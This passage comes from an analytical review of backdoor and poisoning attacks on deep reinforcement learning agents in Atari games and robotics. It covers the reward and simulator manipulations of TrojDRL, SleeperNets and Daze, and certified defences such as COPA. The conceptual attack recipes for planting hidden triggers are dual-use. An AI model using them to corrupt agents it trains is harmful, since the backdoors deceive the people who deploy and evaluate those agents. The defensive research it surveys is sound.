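| *BankHeist* | 1,308.4 | 56.4 | 1,126.0 | 9.4 |

Training under attack gave no protection against PGD in these games. It also lowered the clean return, with a normalised loss of 0.26 in *Pong* and 0.25 in *Freeway*. These losses confirm that altered frames can damage learning, and suggest that agents do not always keep their original skill when the attack leaves many frames untouched.

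It does not directly contradict the recovery at 40%, however. The attack rate was higher, and training lasted only 6 million frames, whereas the example runs in *rl-attack*, Behzadan and Munir's published code, are 200 million steps long. The agents may also have had a simpler input, since *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) says that the robust agents from the same paper see one frame at a time instead of four.

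*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) shows more clearly how narrow the protection can be. Two of its *Pong* DQNs, trained on altered frames with a pixel limit of 10/255, scored 20.1 and 20.7 against a version of FGSM but −16.7 and −17.7 against 30-step PGD. A third training run of the same method scored −21.0 against PGD. The second 2017 study tested agents with the same FGSM attack they had trained on, so the improvement it found may be little evidence of protection against other attacks.

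Other defences change how the agent is trained rather than relying on it to learn from the altered frames it happens to store. Zhang, Chen and colleagues add a penalty during training whenever a small pixel change could alter the agent's preferred action. Their agent kept its perfect score in *Pong* when pixel changes were limited to 1/255, but in the 2022 comparison an agent trained with a version of this penalty lost every point at 10/255. *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trains a separate student network alongside the Q-network and reports resistance to strong attacks during both training and testing. The 2025 survey by Wu and colleagues still lists generalisation among the main challenges in securing deep reinforcement learning.

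## Hidden triggers planted in Atari agents

The attackers in Behzadan and Munir's study altered frames as subtly as they could, and the damage showed whenever the agent played. A backdoored agent, by contrast, plays normally until its trigger appears.

### Why a backdoor passes ordinary tests

Suppose that three DQNs have learned *Breakout*. One had honest training, one suffered an untargeted attack, and one has a backdoor that makes it keep its paddle still whenever a small grey patch appears in a corner of the screen. These scores are invented:

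| Agent | Clean return | Return with the patch on every frame | Stays still when the patch appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unattacked | 350 | 345 | 30% |
| Damaged by an untargeted attack | 35 | 34 | 30% |
| Backdoored | 344 | 3 | 97% |

An evaluator looking for general damage measures the clean return. The damaged agent has a normalised loss of 0.90 and fails the test. The backdoored agent passes because its loss is 0.02, which is smaller than the usual difference between two unpoisoned training runs. The other two columns would expose the backdoor, but to fill them in the evaluator has to show the agent the right patch, and a patch of 3 by 3 pixels with 256 shades per pixel can take about 5 × 10²¹ forms.

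The test with the patch also needs the unattacked agent as a control. Tiny pixel changes can make a DQN trained without an attack lose every point in *Pong*, so a low score with the patch is evidence of a backdoor only if the unattacked agent plays well with the same patch.

More training in the uncorrupted game may not remove a backdoor. The trigger never appears there, so exploring never produces the transitions that would correct the agent's estimates for triggered frames. In the corridor, by contrast, an agent misled about the chest could correct its estimate by exploring. Updates for ordinary frames can still weaken the backdoor, because the agent uses the same weights for all frames.

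### Fixed rewards for obeying a trigger

In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) planted what they believe were the first backdoors in deep reinforcement learning agents. They trained the agents on six Atari games with an advantage actor-critic method, which is not value-based because it trains a separate policy network and uses value estimates only to guide that training.

At regular intervals during training, the attacker stamps a patch on a frame, then sets the reward to +1 if the agent takes the target action and to −1 otherwise. A stronger attacker also overrides the agent's action, so that the target action is taken on half of the stamped frames. Stamping 20,000 of 80 million training frames, or 0.025%, was enough to plant these targeted triggers. Kiourti and colleagues also planted untargeted triggers, which make the agent act at random. For these, the attacker replaces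 the agent's action on each stamped frame with a random one and rewards it. Untargeted triggers required more stamped frames than targeted ones.

In *Breakout*, agents with targeted triggers lost a life after an average of 24 to 26 consecutive frames with the patch, and the agent with the untargeted trigger after 20. An unattacked agent lasted 723 frames with the patch. Without it, the backdoored agents lasted an average of 621 to 741 frames and the unattacked one 613. These averages have standard deviations of several hundred frames, so they are not evidence that the backdoors harmed normal play.

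Cui, Han and colleagues (2024), in *BadRL*, reduced the share of poisoned training steps to 0.003% by choosing the frames more carefully. Their attacker first estimates the game's true Q-values in a clean simulator, then calculates how much the target action a† would cost in each state:

attack value = max Q\*(s, a) − Q\*(s, a†)

If the target action in the corridor is to leave, the attack value is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 on square 3 and 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 on square 1, so the attacker would stamp frames on square 3 first. Cui and colleagues also fit the trigger's pattern to each frame, and report a success rate of almost 100%. The attack uses the attacker's own Q-values. The victim may not learn Q-values, and the attacker does not need to know which algorithm the victim uses.

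*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) analyses how fixed false rewards can be too small to change the agent's behaviour. Suppose the chest in the corridor holds 10 points instead of 1, and the attacker wants the agent to leave on square 2 when it sees the trigger. Leaving brings the false reward of +1. Stepping right brings −1 but leads to the chest, so it is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and the agent ignores the trigger. The attacker would need to give more than +4.5 for leaving and the matching penalty for stepping right. BadRL's attacker prefers states where the target action loses the agent a lot of real reward, so a fixed false reward is most likely to be too small in those states.

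Larger rewards can spoil normal play, because an agent may collect more of them by making the game last longer. In one example from Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, this leads the agent to take a slow path instead of a fast one. They use two small games to prove that fixed rewards can't always achieve both high attack success and an unchanged clean return, whatever their size and however often the trigger appears.

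In the SleeperNets attack, the attacker waits until an episode ends and then adjusts each false reward based on what happened next. In the corridor, the attacker subtracts the discounted value of the chest, so the false reward for stepping right is −1 − 9 = −10. Stepping right then has a total value of −10 + 9 = −1, compared with +1 for leaving, so the agent leaves. The attacker also raises the reward for the step from square 1 to square 2, so that arriving at a triggered frame looks no worse than arriving at an ordinary one.

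Reward clipping would turn the −10 back into −1 and defeat the attack, unless the attacker edits transitions after the agent clips their rewards but before they enter a DQN's replay memory.

Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, compared these attacks on four Atari games, with the trigger on 0.3% of training frames. SleeperNets' success rate was 100% in every game, while TrojDRL's ranged from 88.2% to 98.6%. The attacked agents used PPO, which again learns a policy directly. *TooBadRL* (2025), which optimises the trigger, likewise tests only policy-based methods (PPO, TRPO and A2C).

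### How a corrupted simulator plants a backdoor

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* also introduces an attack called Daze and tests it on DQNs as well. The attacker releases a simulator with a hidden flaw, and the victim trains an agent in it. Many robotics simulators only receive actions and return states, while the victim's own code computes the rewards. The attacker therefore cannot see or change the rewards, and does not know what task the agent will learn.

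During training, the simulator works as follows:

1. With a small probability, it adds the trigger to the frame it returns.
2. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator does not carry it out. It returns the same frame without the trigger, and play continues normally.
3. If the agent responds with any other action, the simulator carries out eight random actions in a row, whatever the agent chooses. It marks the frames during this period with a second signal.

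Random play is worse than skilled play in almost any game, so the agent learns that ignoring the trigger leads to low returns. All the rewards are correct for what happened in the game. The simulator only changes which actions are carried out, so they no longer depend on what the agent chose.

Suppose the original corridor, with a chest worth 1 point, has this flaw, and the target action is to leave on square 1. If the agent chooses to leave when the trigger appears, it stays on square 1, which is worth 0.81, and loses one step, so leaving is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73. If it steps right, random actions decide the rest of the game, and the expected return is about 0.51. The agent therefore learns to leave whenever it sees the trigger. In a corridor without the flaw, leaving ends the game for 0.5 points instead of 0.81.

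The attack hardly worsens normal play. Once the agent has learned to take the attacker's chosen action when the trigger appears, a triggered frame is worth almost as much as the same frame without the trigger, so the Q-learning update passes only a small error back to earlier states. Rathbun and colleagues prove that any policy that is optimal in the corrupted game always takes the chosen action when the trigger appears and is also optimal in the true game. The proof assumes that no optimal policy acts at random, and it does not establish how close a DQN will come to such a policy.

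In the proof, obeying the trigger carries no penalty, but in the practical version it delays the agent by one step. This delay could matter in *Breakout*, where eight random moves may do no harm while the ball is far from the paddle, so ignoring the trigger could look slightly better than obeying it. In *Q\*bert*, a random hop can take the creature off the pyramid at any moment. If this reasoning is right, Daze should be harder to plant in *Breakout* than in *Q\*bert*.

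### Results for deep Q-networks

Rathbun and colleagues call their DQN results preliminary. They trained agents on both games for 15 million steps with five seeds each, and tested them over 100 games. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations:

| Game | Frames with the trigger in training | Attack success rate | Clean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Q\*bert* | None | Not reported | 13,574 (910) |
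| | 0.3% | 96.5% (2.3) | 13,529 (1,498) |
| | 1% | 95.0% (3.0) | 12,805 (3,365) |
| *Breakout* | None | Not reported | 348.8 (47.8) |
| | 0.3% | 74.1% (17.1) | 333.7 (89.9) |
| | 1% | 90.1% (6.6) | 320.8 (60.8) |

The paper describes success rates above 90% in both games, but *Breakout* exceeds 90% only at the higher poisoning rate. At 0.3% poisoning, the 95% interval for the success rate is about 53% to 95%, if the standard deviation measures variation between the five seeds.

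For a DQN, these rates are larger than they may look. With batches of 32 transitions, a rate of 0.3% means that roughly one update in ten includes a triggered frame as the starting state. At 1%, the figure is just over one in four, and at TrojDRL's 0.025% it would be about one in 125. There is no evidence here that a DQN would learn a trigger from so few examples. The rates also leave out the frames on which the simulator played at random, which added another 0.12% in *Q\*bert* and 0.19% in *Breakout* in the PPO experiments.

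The clean returns correspond to normalised losses of less than 0.01 and 0.06 in *Q\*bert*, and 0.04 and 0.08 in *Breakout*. All four are small, but five seeds are too few to rule out larger losses. In *Breakout* at 1%, the difference from the unattacked agents is 28 points, with a 95% interval of roughly ±80, so the attack may have lowered the agents' score by almost a third or not at all.

At the 0.3% rate, PPO agents obeyed the trigger more often than the DQNs did, 99.3% of the time in *Q\*bert* and 97.6% in *Breakout*. Daze also had nearly perfect success on three simulated robot tasks with TD3, which learns Q-values alongside a policy. Rathbun and colleagues think this is because TD3, like a DQN, updates its estimates from the estimated value of the next state, so it quickly learns that the marked frames are bad. That explanation would suggest that DQNs obey more often than PPO agents,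 the opposite of the Atari result. The delay in obeying could explain why *Breakout* was harder than *Q\*bert* for the DQNs, but it doesn't explain why PPO agents obeyed so often there.

The paper also doesn't report how often unattacked DQNs choose the target action when they see the trigger. Chance is very unlikely to explain the 95% rate in *Q\*bert*, which has six actions, but the missing figure matters more for the 74.1% rate in *Breakout*, which has four. The paper doesn't give the DQNs' scores with the trigger on screen either, so the experiments measure how often the trigger produces the target action but not how much harm this does.

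Raising the poisoning rate in *Breakout* increased the success rate by 16 percentage points and lowered the average clean return by 13 points. An attacker would expect this trade-off, although the drop in return is well within the noise. The paper's clearest example is a robot-driving task with PPO agents, where a version of SleeperNets adapted to continuous actions had a success rate of 99.8% but an average clean return of 158.6, compared with 238.4 for unattacked agents. Daze had a success rate of 92.3% and a clean return of 226.7. The SleeperNets returns had a standard deviation of 137.7, so a few failed runs probably account for much of the drop. An attacker who can train several agents could discard those runs, but one who releases a simulator has to accept the result of the victim's run.

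### Small pixel changes aimed at one state

In *Execute Order 66*, Foley, Fowl and colleagues (2022) tried to make a PPO agent misbehave in one particular state, the trigger, which it had never seen in training. Their attacker can read the agent's weights and works out which change to them would make the agent take the chosen action in that state. The attacker then alters pixels in a small share of the training frames, leaving rewards and actions unchanged, until the agent's normal update points in nearly the same direction as that change. As the agent learns to play, it also learns to take the attacker's action in the trigger state.

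In *Breakout*, changes of at most 1/255 per pixel were enough to impose any of the four actions without lowering the agents' scores. But this was an easy target, because unattacked agents chose all four actions about equally often in the selected state. In *Seaquest*, a submarine game with 18 actions, unattacked agents agreed that the best move in the selected state was to go up and right while firing. Imposing a very different action usually required changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, and the resulting agents played noticeably worse. Agents made to go up and right without firing did not play noticeably worse. The trade-off between attack success and clean return therefore seems to depend on how much the imposed action conflicts with good play.

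A second version used a visible trigger, a watermark of vertical lines over a quarter of the screen. Again, the attack lowered performance only slightly in *Breakout* and more in *Seaquest*, although all the agents could still play reasonably well without the watermark.

The attack depends heavily on access to the agent. When Foley and colleagues calculated the pixel changes on a different network, the attack failed in *Breakout* even though they altered every training frame by up to 8/255. The attack may also be less effective on a DQN. Unlike PPO, a DQN may reuse a frame long after the weights have changed, when the altered pixels no longer push the update in the intended direction. But each altered frame would also have many chances to influence the network. Foley and colleagues did not test a DQN, so it is unclear which effect would be larger.

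### Detection and removal

Detectors borrowed from image classification did poorly in early tests. Kiourti and colleagues tried activation clustering, which looks for a separate group of poisoned examples in a network's internal responses. It missed the backdoor when 0.025% of the data was poisoned, and even at 10% it put frames stamped with the trigger in the same group as clean ones. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small patch that forces a particular action, did better. For one *Breakout* agent, it found a patch that looked enough like the trigger that a defender could arguably have recognised it.

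More recent methods monitor the agent while it plays. In *PolicyGuard*, Guo and Huang (2026) record 20,000 episodes of the agent's play in a clean environment and fit a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty. During later play, they flag steps where the agent's behaviour makes the model unusually uncertain. They measure detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Against TrojDRL, the method reached 0.857 in *Pong*, 0.869 in *Breakout* and 0.842 in *Space Invaders*. An older detector called STRIP did better, averaging 0.900, but it needs the agent's action probabilities as well as its actions.

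Guo and Huang then replaced the learned backdoor with a simple rule in the agent's code that switches to a second policy when the trigger appears. STRIP and two other older detectors dropped to about 0.5 on the Atari games, while PolicyGuard averaged 0.868. SHINE averaged 0.826 but needs the whole episode to identify the triggered steps.

Such scores can still mean many false alarms. Against a newer attack, Q-Incept, PolicyGuard caught 75.3% of triggered steps in *Pong* and wrongly flagged 10.1% of normal ones. If the trigger appeared on ten of the 2,500 decisions in a game, PolicyGuard would catch seven or eight of them and raise about 250 false alarms. Guo and Huang's test data had equal numbers of triggered and normal steps, which hides this problem.

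Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, also try to stop the harm. They measure how far the agent's action probabilities depart from their usual averages, and if the departure lasts for five steps, they replace the agent's action half of the time. They compared the method with SHINE and with retraining the agent in the clean game. These are the average returns under TrojDRL:

| Game | No trigger, no defence | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, after retraining | Trigger, SHINE | Trigger, BehaviorGuard |
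|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 445.3 | 33.1 | 309.0 | 570.9 | 517.8 |
| *Space Invaders* | 722.2 | 114.1 | 752.0 | 951.5 | 783.2 |
| *Pong* | 16.9 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 17.9 | 18.2 |

Retraining restored most of the score in *Breakout* and all of it in *Space Invaders*, so updates on ordinary frames can sometimes erase a backdoor. In *Pong*, retraining barely helped and lowered the score without the trigger from 16.9 to 7.1.

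The defence SHINE reconstructs the trigger and then retrains the agent to ignore it. SHINE worked well against TrojDRL, but it recovered only 72% of the lost performance against an attack that keeps its false rewards within a normal range, while BehaviorGuard recovered all of it. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* reports that its backdoor evaded two leading defences, including SHINE.

When BehaviorGuard replaces an action, it uses the one the agent most often took at the same time step in clean games, regardless of what is on the screen now. The Brute plays in a similar way, so the method may depend on games unfolding much the same way each time. Sticky actions would be a good test of this. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs records of clean behaviour, and they have not yet tested it against attackers who try to keep the agent's action probabilities normal.

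BehaviorGuard and STRIP need some adaptation to work with a DQN because they use action probabilities, which a DQN does not output. A defender could convert its Q-values with softmax, although the result would depend on how sharply the conversion favours the best action. PolicyGuard needs only the frames and the chosen actions. The only value-based learner Yu and colleagues tested was QMIX, which trains teams of agents, and the task was not an Atari game. A trigger cut QMIX's win rate from 99.1% to 21.9%. BehaviorGuard restored it to 96.9% and SHINE to 98.6%, so defences can at least sometimes neutralise a backdoor in value-based agents.

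*Plan2Cleanse* (2026) addresses games in which an opponent's moves serve as the trigger. It searches for sequences of moves that make the agent's return collapse, then plans the agent's play to avoid them.

With Daze, a victim whose only simulator is corrupt has no clean environment in which to record normal behaviour. Rathbun and colleagues say that no existing defence applies directly, and recommend simulators whose code the user can inspect. For Atari games, a defender could also replay the agent's recorded actions in a trusted copy of the emulator. The emulator is deterministic, so the frames would soon stop matching wherever Daze had ignored or replaced an action. Sticky actions would make this check harder, since even an uncorrupted emulator would then ignore some of the agent's choices. Rathbun and colleagues similarly expect attackers to hide Daze among the random disturbances that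 robotics simulators add to make agents more robust.

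## Poisoned datasets in offline learning

A defender who suspects Daze can at least compare the corrupt simulator with a trusted one. In *offline learning*, the agent trains on a fixed set of recorded play instead of a simulator, and the recordings may come from strangers. The agent does not act in the game until training is over.

Learning offline from a fixed dataset helps the attacker in two ways. The attacker can read all the data before changing any of it and pick the most influential records to corrupt. The agent also can't correct a false value by trying the action again.

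Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 recorded games in the corridor, and only ten of them reach the chest. An attacker changes two of those ten rewards from 1 to −1, which lowers the average reward at the chest to 0.6. From square 1, walking to the chest is then worth 0.81 × 0.6 = 0.486, just below the 0.5 for leaving, so an agent that learns the averages leaves at once. Longer training on the dataset doesn't correct this, because it reuses the same ten rewards, whereas playing would bring new, true rewards from the chest.

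*Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of tampering. An attacker who edits a finished dataset changes individual transitions and leaves the surrounding records intact. An attacker who interferes during data collection can change the rest of the trajectory, because one false action leads to different later states. Liu and colleagues therefore count the whole trajectory as corrupted in that case, however few steps the attacker changed.

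### Measured losses

*Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Qiu, Zhao and Li, 2025) measured the damage from poisoning to four offline learners on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. All four learn Q-values, but a separate network picks the action because the robot's movements are continuous. CQL lowers its estimates for actions missing from the data. BCQ and BEAR keep the policy close to the recorded actions, and IQL avoids estimating the value of any action outside the data.

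The attacker changes each record in proportion to the difference between the target and the current estimate in the Q-learning update, because records with larger differences move the network's weights more. If the differences for two records are 3 and 1, the first record gets a change three times as large. The attacker alters each record in the direction that increases the difference fastest.

These are the average clean returns over five seeds in the setting where the attack did most damage:

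| Learner | Unpoisoned data | Random noise | Calculated changes to random records | Changes in proportion to the difference | Loss in the last case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 3,718 | 3,152 | 2,129 | 681 | 82% |
| BCQ | 2,984 | 2,751 | 1,653 | 522 | 83% |
| BEAR | 2,763 | 2,526 | 1,524 | 411 | 85% |
| IQL | 1,779 | 1,746 | 1,587 | 1,197 | 33% |

Random noise reduced CQL's return by only 15%, so most of the damage came from the attacker's choices. IQL lost the least and had the best return under the strongest attack, but it had by far the worst return on unpoisoned data. In the mildest setting, it again had the lowest return of the four, 1,527 against CQL's 2,693. The best learner therefore depends on how much poisoning the user expects.

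Qiu and colleagues label each setting with two numbers, apparently the share of records changed and the size of each change. The setting in the table is (0.01, 0.5), and the mildest is (0.1, 0.05). The first does more harm although the product of the two numbers is the same, which could mean that a few large changes do more harm than many small ones. It could also be because the first setting has a larger budget, since their method limits the sum of the squared changes, and that sum is ten times as large in the first setting as in the second.

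These results need confirmation. The paper is an unreviewed technical report that misattributes at least two of the works it cites. It reports no measure of variation between seeds and no test of its claim that the attack evades detectors. It also claims that its attack beat the strongest alternative in every setting, but in one CQL setting the return was lower under the alternative (859) than under the paper's attack (924).

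*Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) describes another attack, which exploits rare behaviour. The attacker groups similar states and actions, then finds the sequences of groups that occur least often. In driving data, these might be turns among long stretches of straight road. The attacker then alters the rare sequences slightly so that they resemble common ones. Zhou and colleagues report that altering 1% of the data by 5% can reduce an agent's performance by 90%.

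Their explanation is that gaps in the data multiply over several steps. If a good policy takes the right action twice as often as the recorded players did at each of five steps, the full sequence is 2⁵ = 32 times as common in the policy's play as in the data. Their upper limit on the error in the Q-values can grow at the same rate, though the actual errors may grow more slowly. In the corridor, all the evidence about the chest came from ten games, which shows why rare sequences are good targets for poisoning.

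Many recent studies use random rather than planned corruption. A common test corrupts 30% of the data. *ADG* (2025) notes that corruption does more harm when data are scarce. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) describes IQL as robust to several kinds of corruption, which fits IQL's small loss on Walker2d.

*Drift Q-Learning* (2026) replaced 20%, 30% or 40% of the actions in two datasets with random ones. Its own learner did best at every level on a cube task. On a maze task, ReBRAC did better at 20% and 30% but fell behind at 40%. The actions were replaced during data collection, so the records may accurately show what the random actions led to. Accurate records of poor actions are less of a problem for a value-based learner than false records are.

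### A vote among separately trained policies

Measured losses apply only to the attacks that someone has tried. A *certificate* is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change an action or push the return below some level. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, present what they call the first method for certifying offline reinforcement learning against poisoning. It works as follows:

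1. Divide the trajectories into groups, for example 50, by a fixed rule that uses only the trajectory itself. For Atari games, the rule adds up all the pixel values and takes the remainder after dividing by 50.
2. Train a separate policy on each group.
3. In every state, let the policies vote, and play the action with the most votes.

Adding or removing one trajectory changes only one group, so it can change at most one policy. This requires that training on the same group always produces the same policy.

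Suppose that 31 of the 50 policies vote to move up and 19 vote to stay still. Each policy that the attacker turns from moving up to staying still reduces the lead of 12 by two. After five such changes, moving up still wins by 26 to 24. A sixth makes it 25 to 25, and the rule for breaking ties then decides. The lead therefore guarantees the action against a *poisoning size* of 5 whatever that rule is, and of 6 if ties go to moving up. In general, the tolerated size is

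K = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 1 if ties go to the runner-up and 0 if they go to the winner.

The poisoning size is the number of trajectories added plus the number removed, so replacing one trajectory counts as two. A poisoning size of 5 therefore covers two replacements and one further addition or removal. A replacement can corrupt two policies, because the attacker removes the old trajectory from one group and the new one, which has different pixels, may go into another.

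The proof treats every policy from a changed group as if the attacker controlled it completely. A group in the *Freeway* dataset has about 2,400 trajectories, and a single false one might have hardly any effect, so the true tolerance may be much higher than the certified one. The certified poisoning size also cannot exceed 25, even when all 50 policies agree and however large the dataset is. Training more policies would raise this limit but leave less data for each.

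### Pooling votes over time

The vote can be close at the moments that matter most, such as when the ball approaches the paddle, so Wu and colleagues also test a version that adds up the votes from the last few steps.

In one example, six policies choose between two actions. On the current step they split three to three, the tie-breaking rule picks the first action, and a single corrupted policy can reverse the choice. Pooling the votes from the last seven steps gives the first action 36 votes and the second 6. Each corrupted policy can switch at most seven votes, which reduces the lead of 30 by up to 14. Two corrupted policies therefore leave a lead of at least 2, so the pooled vote tolerates a poisoning size of 2.

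A third version automatically uses the number of steps that gives the largest average lead. In the same example, it tolerates a poisoning size of only 1, because an attacker who controls two policies can also make it switch to using votes from the current step alone.

Pooling works only if the right action stays the same for several steps, as in *Freeway*, where the chicken should move forward most of the time. In *Breakout*, the paddle must change direction often, so votes from earlier steps can make it react too late.

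### Which learners and games had stronger guarantees

Wu and colleagues trained the policies with DQN and two *distributional* learners, which estimate the range of possible returns instead of only the average. QR-DQN represents this range with a set of equally likely returns for each action. C51 assigns a probability to each of 51 fixed returns. The third game, Highway, is a driving simulator in which a car makes 30 decisions in traffic.

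The table shows averages over 20 games with 50 policies. The tolerated size measures how stable the actions are, and the return is the clean return within the first 1,000 steps:

| Game | Learner | Tolerated size, one-step vote | Tolerated size, four-step vote | Return, one-step vote | Return, four-step vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Freeway* | DQN | 16.8 | 17.2 | 11.0 | 11.7 |
| | QR-DQN | 16.8 | 17.3 | 11.5 | 12.8 |
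| | C51 | 16.8 | 17.1 | 11.7 | 11.5 |
| *Breakout* | DQN | 2.1 | 1.9 | 60.3 | 15.0 |
| | QR-DQN | 2.1 | 1.9 | 62.8 | 17.3 |
| | C51 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 60.6 | 19.7 |
| Highway | DQN | 7.2 | 6.3 | 29.1 | 13.4 |
| | QR-DQN | 6.5 | 5.0 | 27.6 | 14.1 |
| | C51 | 8.0 | 6.6 | 27.4 | 10.6 |

The amount of poisoning an action tolerates depends far more on the game than on the learner. Actions in *Freeway* tolerate about eight times as much poisoning as those in *Breakout*, where the average tolerance of 2.1 covers barely one replaced trajectory. Pooling four steps slightly strengthens the guarantees in *Freeway* but cuts the return by about half or more in the other two games.

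Wu and colleagues conclude that both distributional learners consistently beat the DQN on action stability. Their averages only partly support this. C51 has the highest tolerated size in *Breakout* and Highway, but all three learners tie in *Freeway*, and QR-DQN is below the DQN in Highway.

Splitting the data can also lower performance. A single DQN trained on all the data scored 12.0 in *Freeway*, 97.6 in *Breakout* and 28.9 in Highway. The vote scored 60.3 in *Breakout*, but the single DQN's score there varied so much between games that the difference could be due to chance.

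To certify a return, COPA works out which actions an attack of a given size could impose in each state, follows every resulting branch of the game and reports the lowest return. An attacker may be able to defeat the winning action but not choose its replacement. Suppose three actions have 10, 9 and 1 votes, ties go to the earlier action, and the attacker can corrupt five policies. The third action can then reach 6 votes, but it wins with 6 only if both rivals drop to 5. They would have to lose nine votes in total, and the attacker can change only five.

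The number of branches grows exponentially, so Wu and colleagues certified returns only for the first 400 steps of *Freeway* and the first 75 of *Breakout*. Without poisoning, the DQN policies score 4 and 2 points in those stretches. The search also assumes a deterministic game, which rules out sticky actions. Within these limits, the distributional learners almost always had higher guaranteed returns than the DQN, and agents trained on *Freeway* again tolerated the most poisoning.

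### Noise that limits the influence of each record

Liu and colleagues avoid the search by using *differential privacy*, a technique for training on personal data without revealing whether any one person's record was included. It keeps the influence of each record small, which also limits what a false record can do. To protect against changed trajectories, each training round does the following:

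1. Draw a random sample of trajectories.
2. Calculate how each trajectory would change the network's weights, and shrink any change that exceeds a fixed limit.
3. Average the changes, add random noise and update the weights.

The noise hides small differences between datasets. If a poisoned dataset differs from the clean one in at most r trajectories, then for any possible result of training,

P(result with clean data) ≤ e^ε × P(result with poisoned data) + δ

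Here ε and δ measure the possible influence of the r trajectories, not exploration or reward changes. ε decreases with more noise and increases with r.

The expected return is the sum, over all possible scores, of the probability of exceeding that score. Since poisoning can reduce each of these probabilities only by a limited amount, it can reduce the expected return only by a limited amount too:

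J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−ε) × (J(clean) − bδ)

where b is the highest possible return. If J(clean) is 16, b is 34, ε is 0.69 and δ is 0.001, the return after poisoning is at least 8.0, or half the clean return.

Liu and colleagues estimate J(clean) by training 50 policies with different noise and playing ten games with each, and they allow for sampling error at 99.9% confidence. Their formula gives a margin of 8.7% of b for these 500 games, or about 3 points in this example, so the guaranteed return would be lower than 8.0. Their certificates therefore hold with high probability, unlike those from a vote, which are certain.

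Unlike robust averaging during online Q-learning, noisy training works with neural networks and does not need repeated states.

### The claim of 7%

Liu and colleagues report that the return in *Freeway* falls by no more than 50% with up to 7.17% of the training trajectories poisoned. They compare this with 0.008% for COPA.

The two percentages refer to datasets of very different sizes. Liu and colleagues' *Freeway* dataset has 976 trajectories, so 7.17% is 70 of them. The COPA dataset has 121,892, so 0.008% is about ten. The newer method thus tolerates about seven times as many corrupted trajectories, although its percentage is about 900 times as high. The number COPA tolerates depends on the votes rather than on the size of the dataset, and ten trajectories out of 976 would be 1%. Liu and colleagues also count an altered trajectory as one change, while COPA counts it as two, so COPA's ten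 changes could be only five altered trajectories.

In *Breakout*, the figures are 2.05% and 0.0075%, or about 75 and 16 trajectories. In both games, the newer certificate covers the expected return of full games, while COPA's covers only shortened games.

The noise lowers the clean return. This table shows the average number of changed trajectories that an action tolerates, next to the clean return:

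| Game | Training | DQN return | DQN tolerated size | C51 return | C51 tolerated size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Freeway* | No noise | 20.1 | None certified | 21.3 | None certified |
| | Noise 1 | 16.9 | 32.6 | 16.1 | 22.1 |
| | Noise 2 | 16.6 | 58.7 | 15.3 | 37.8 |
| | Noise 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 | 15.1 | 49.7 |
| | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 | 16.4 | 9.7 |
| *Breakout* | No noise | 385.4 | None certified | 389.3 | None certified |
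| | Noise 1 | 366.6 | 3.2 | 369.0 | 3.9 |
| | Noise 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 | 270.4 | 9.3 |
| | Noise 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 | 102.7 | 21.7 |
| | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 | 330.1 | 6.3 |

At the highest noise level, the DQN's return falls by 20% in *Freeway* and 30% in *Breakout*, while C51's falls by 29% and 74%. The guarantee limits further loss to 50% of this already reduced return. If the 7.17% figure comes from the DQN with noise 3, the guaranteed return in *Freeway* is about 8 points, 60% below the 20.1 of a DQN trained without noise.

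At similar clean returns, the newer method is far ahead of COPA in *Freeway* (58.7 compared with 10.1) but only slightly ahead in *Breakout* (7.6 compared with 6.6). Liu and colleagues also claim tolerated poisoning sizes about five times COPA's, but that figure is based on the most stable action in each game, not the average one.

C51 had stronger guarantees than the DQN in most of the COPA tests, but the DQN had higher guaranteed returns with noisy training. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the DQN's ability to learn despite the noise. The strength of a guarantee therefore depends on how well the learner works with the defence.

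These guarantees don't cover an attacker who edits one transition in every trajectory. Liu and colleagues can also certify against changed transitions, but they can tolerate only about ten times as many changed transitions as changed trajectories. For *Freeway*, this suggests a limit of roughly 700 of the 2 million transitions, or 0.035%.

### Guaranteed and measured returns

A certificate is a worst-case guarantee that does not measure the effect of any particular attack, and its value depends on the method of proof. In *Freeway* with a noise level of 2, Liu and colleagues use Rényi differential privacy, which tracks the noise more tightly over many updates, to show that the DQN's actions tolerate an average of 58.7 changed trajectories. A simpler form of the proof gives 0.7 for the same training method and noise level.

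Liu and colleagues also attacked their own defence on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, using an agent trained with IQL and noise 2. In some trajectories, they replaced all the rewards with random numbers or flipped their signs. Without poisoning, the agent's average return was 87.0, compared with 96.5 for one trained without noise.

| Trajectories poisoned | Return with random rewards | Return with flipped rewards | Guaranteed return |
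|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.7 | 68.5 | 48.8 |
| 20% | 75.9 | 61.0 | 23.2 |

At 20% corruption, the guarantee allows a loss of 73%, but flipping the rewards caused a loss of 30%. Without results for an undefended agent under the same attacks, we can't tell how much of this resistance came from the noise. The attacks were also mild, because flipping a random 20% of rewards shrinks the average rewards but doesn't change how the actions rank. An attacker who chose the trajectories and false rewards more carefully could probably do more damage. The worst attack on 10% of the trajectories could reduce the return to anywhere between the guaranteed 48.8 and the measured 68.5.
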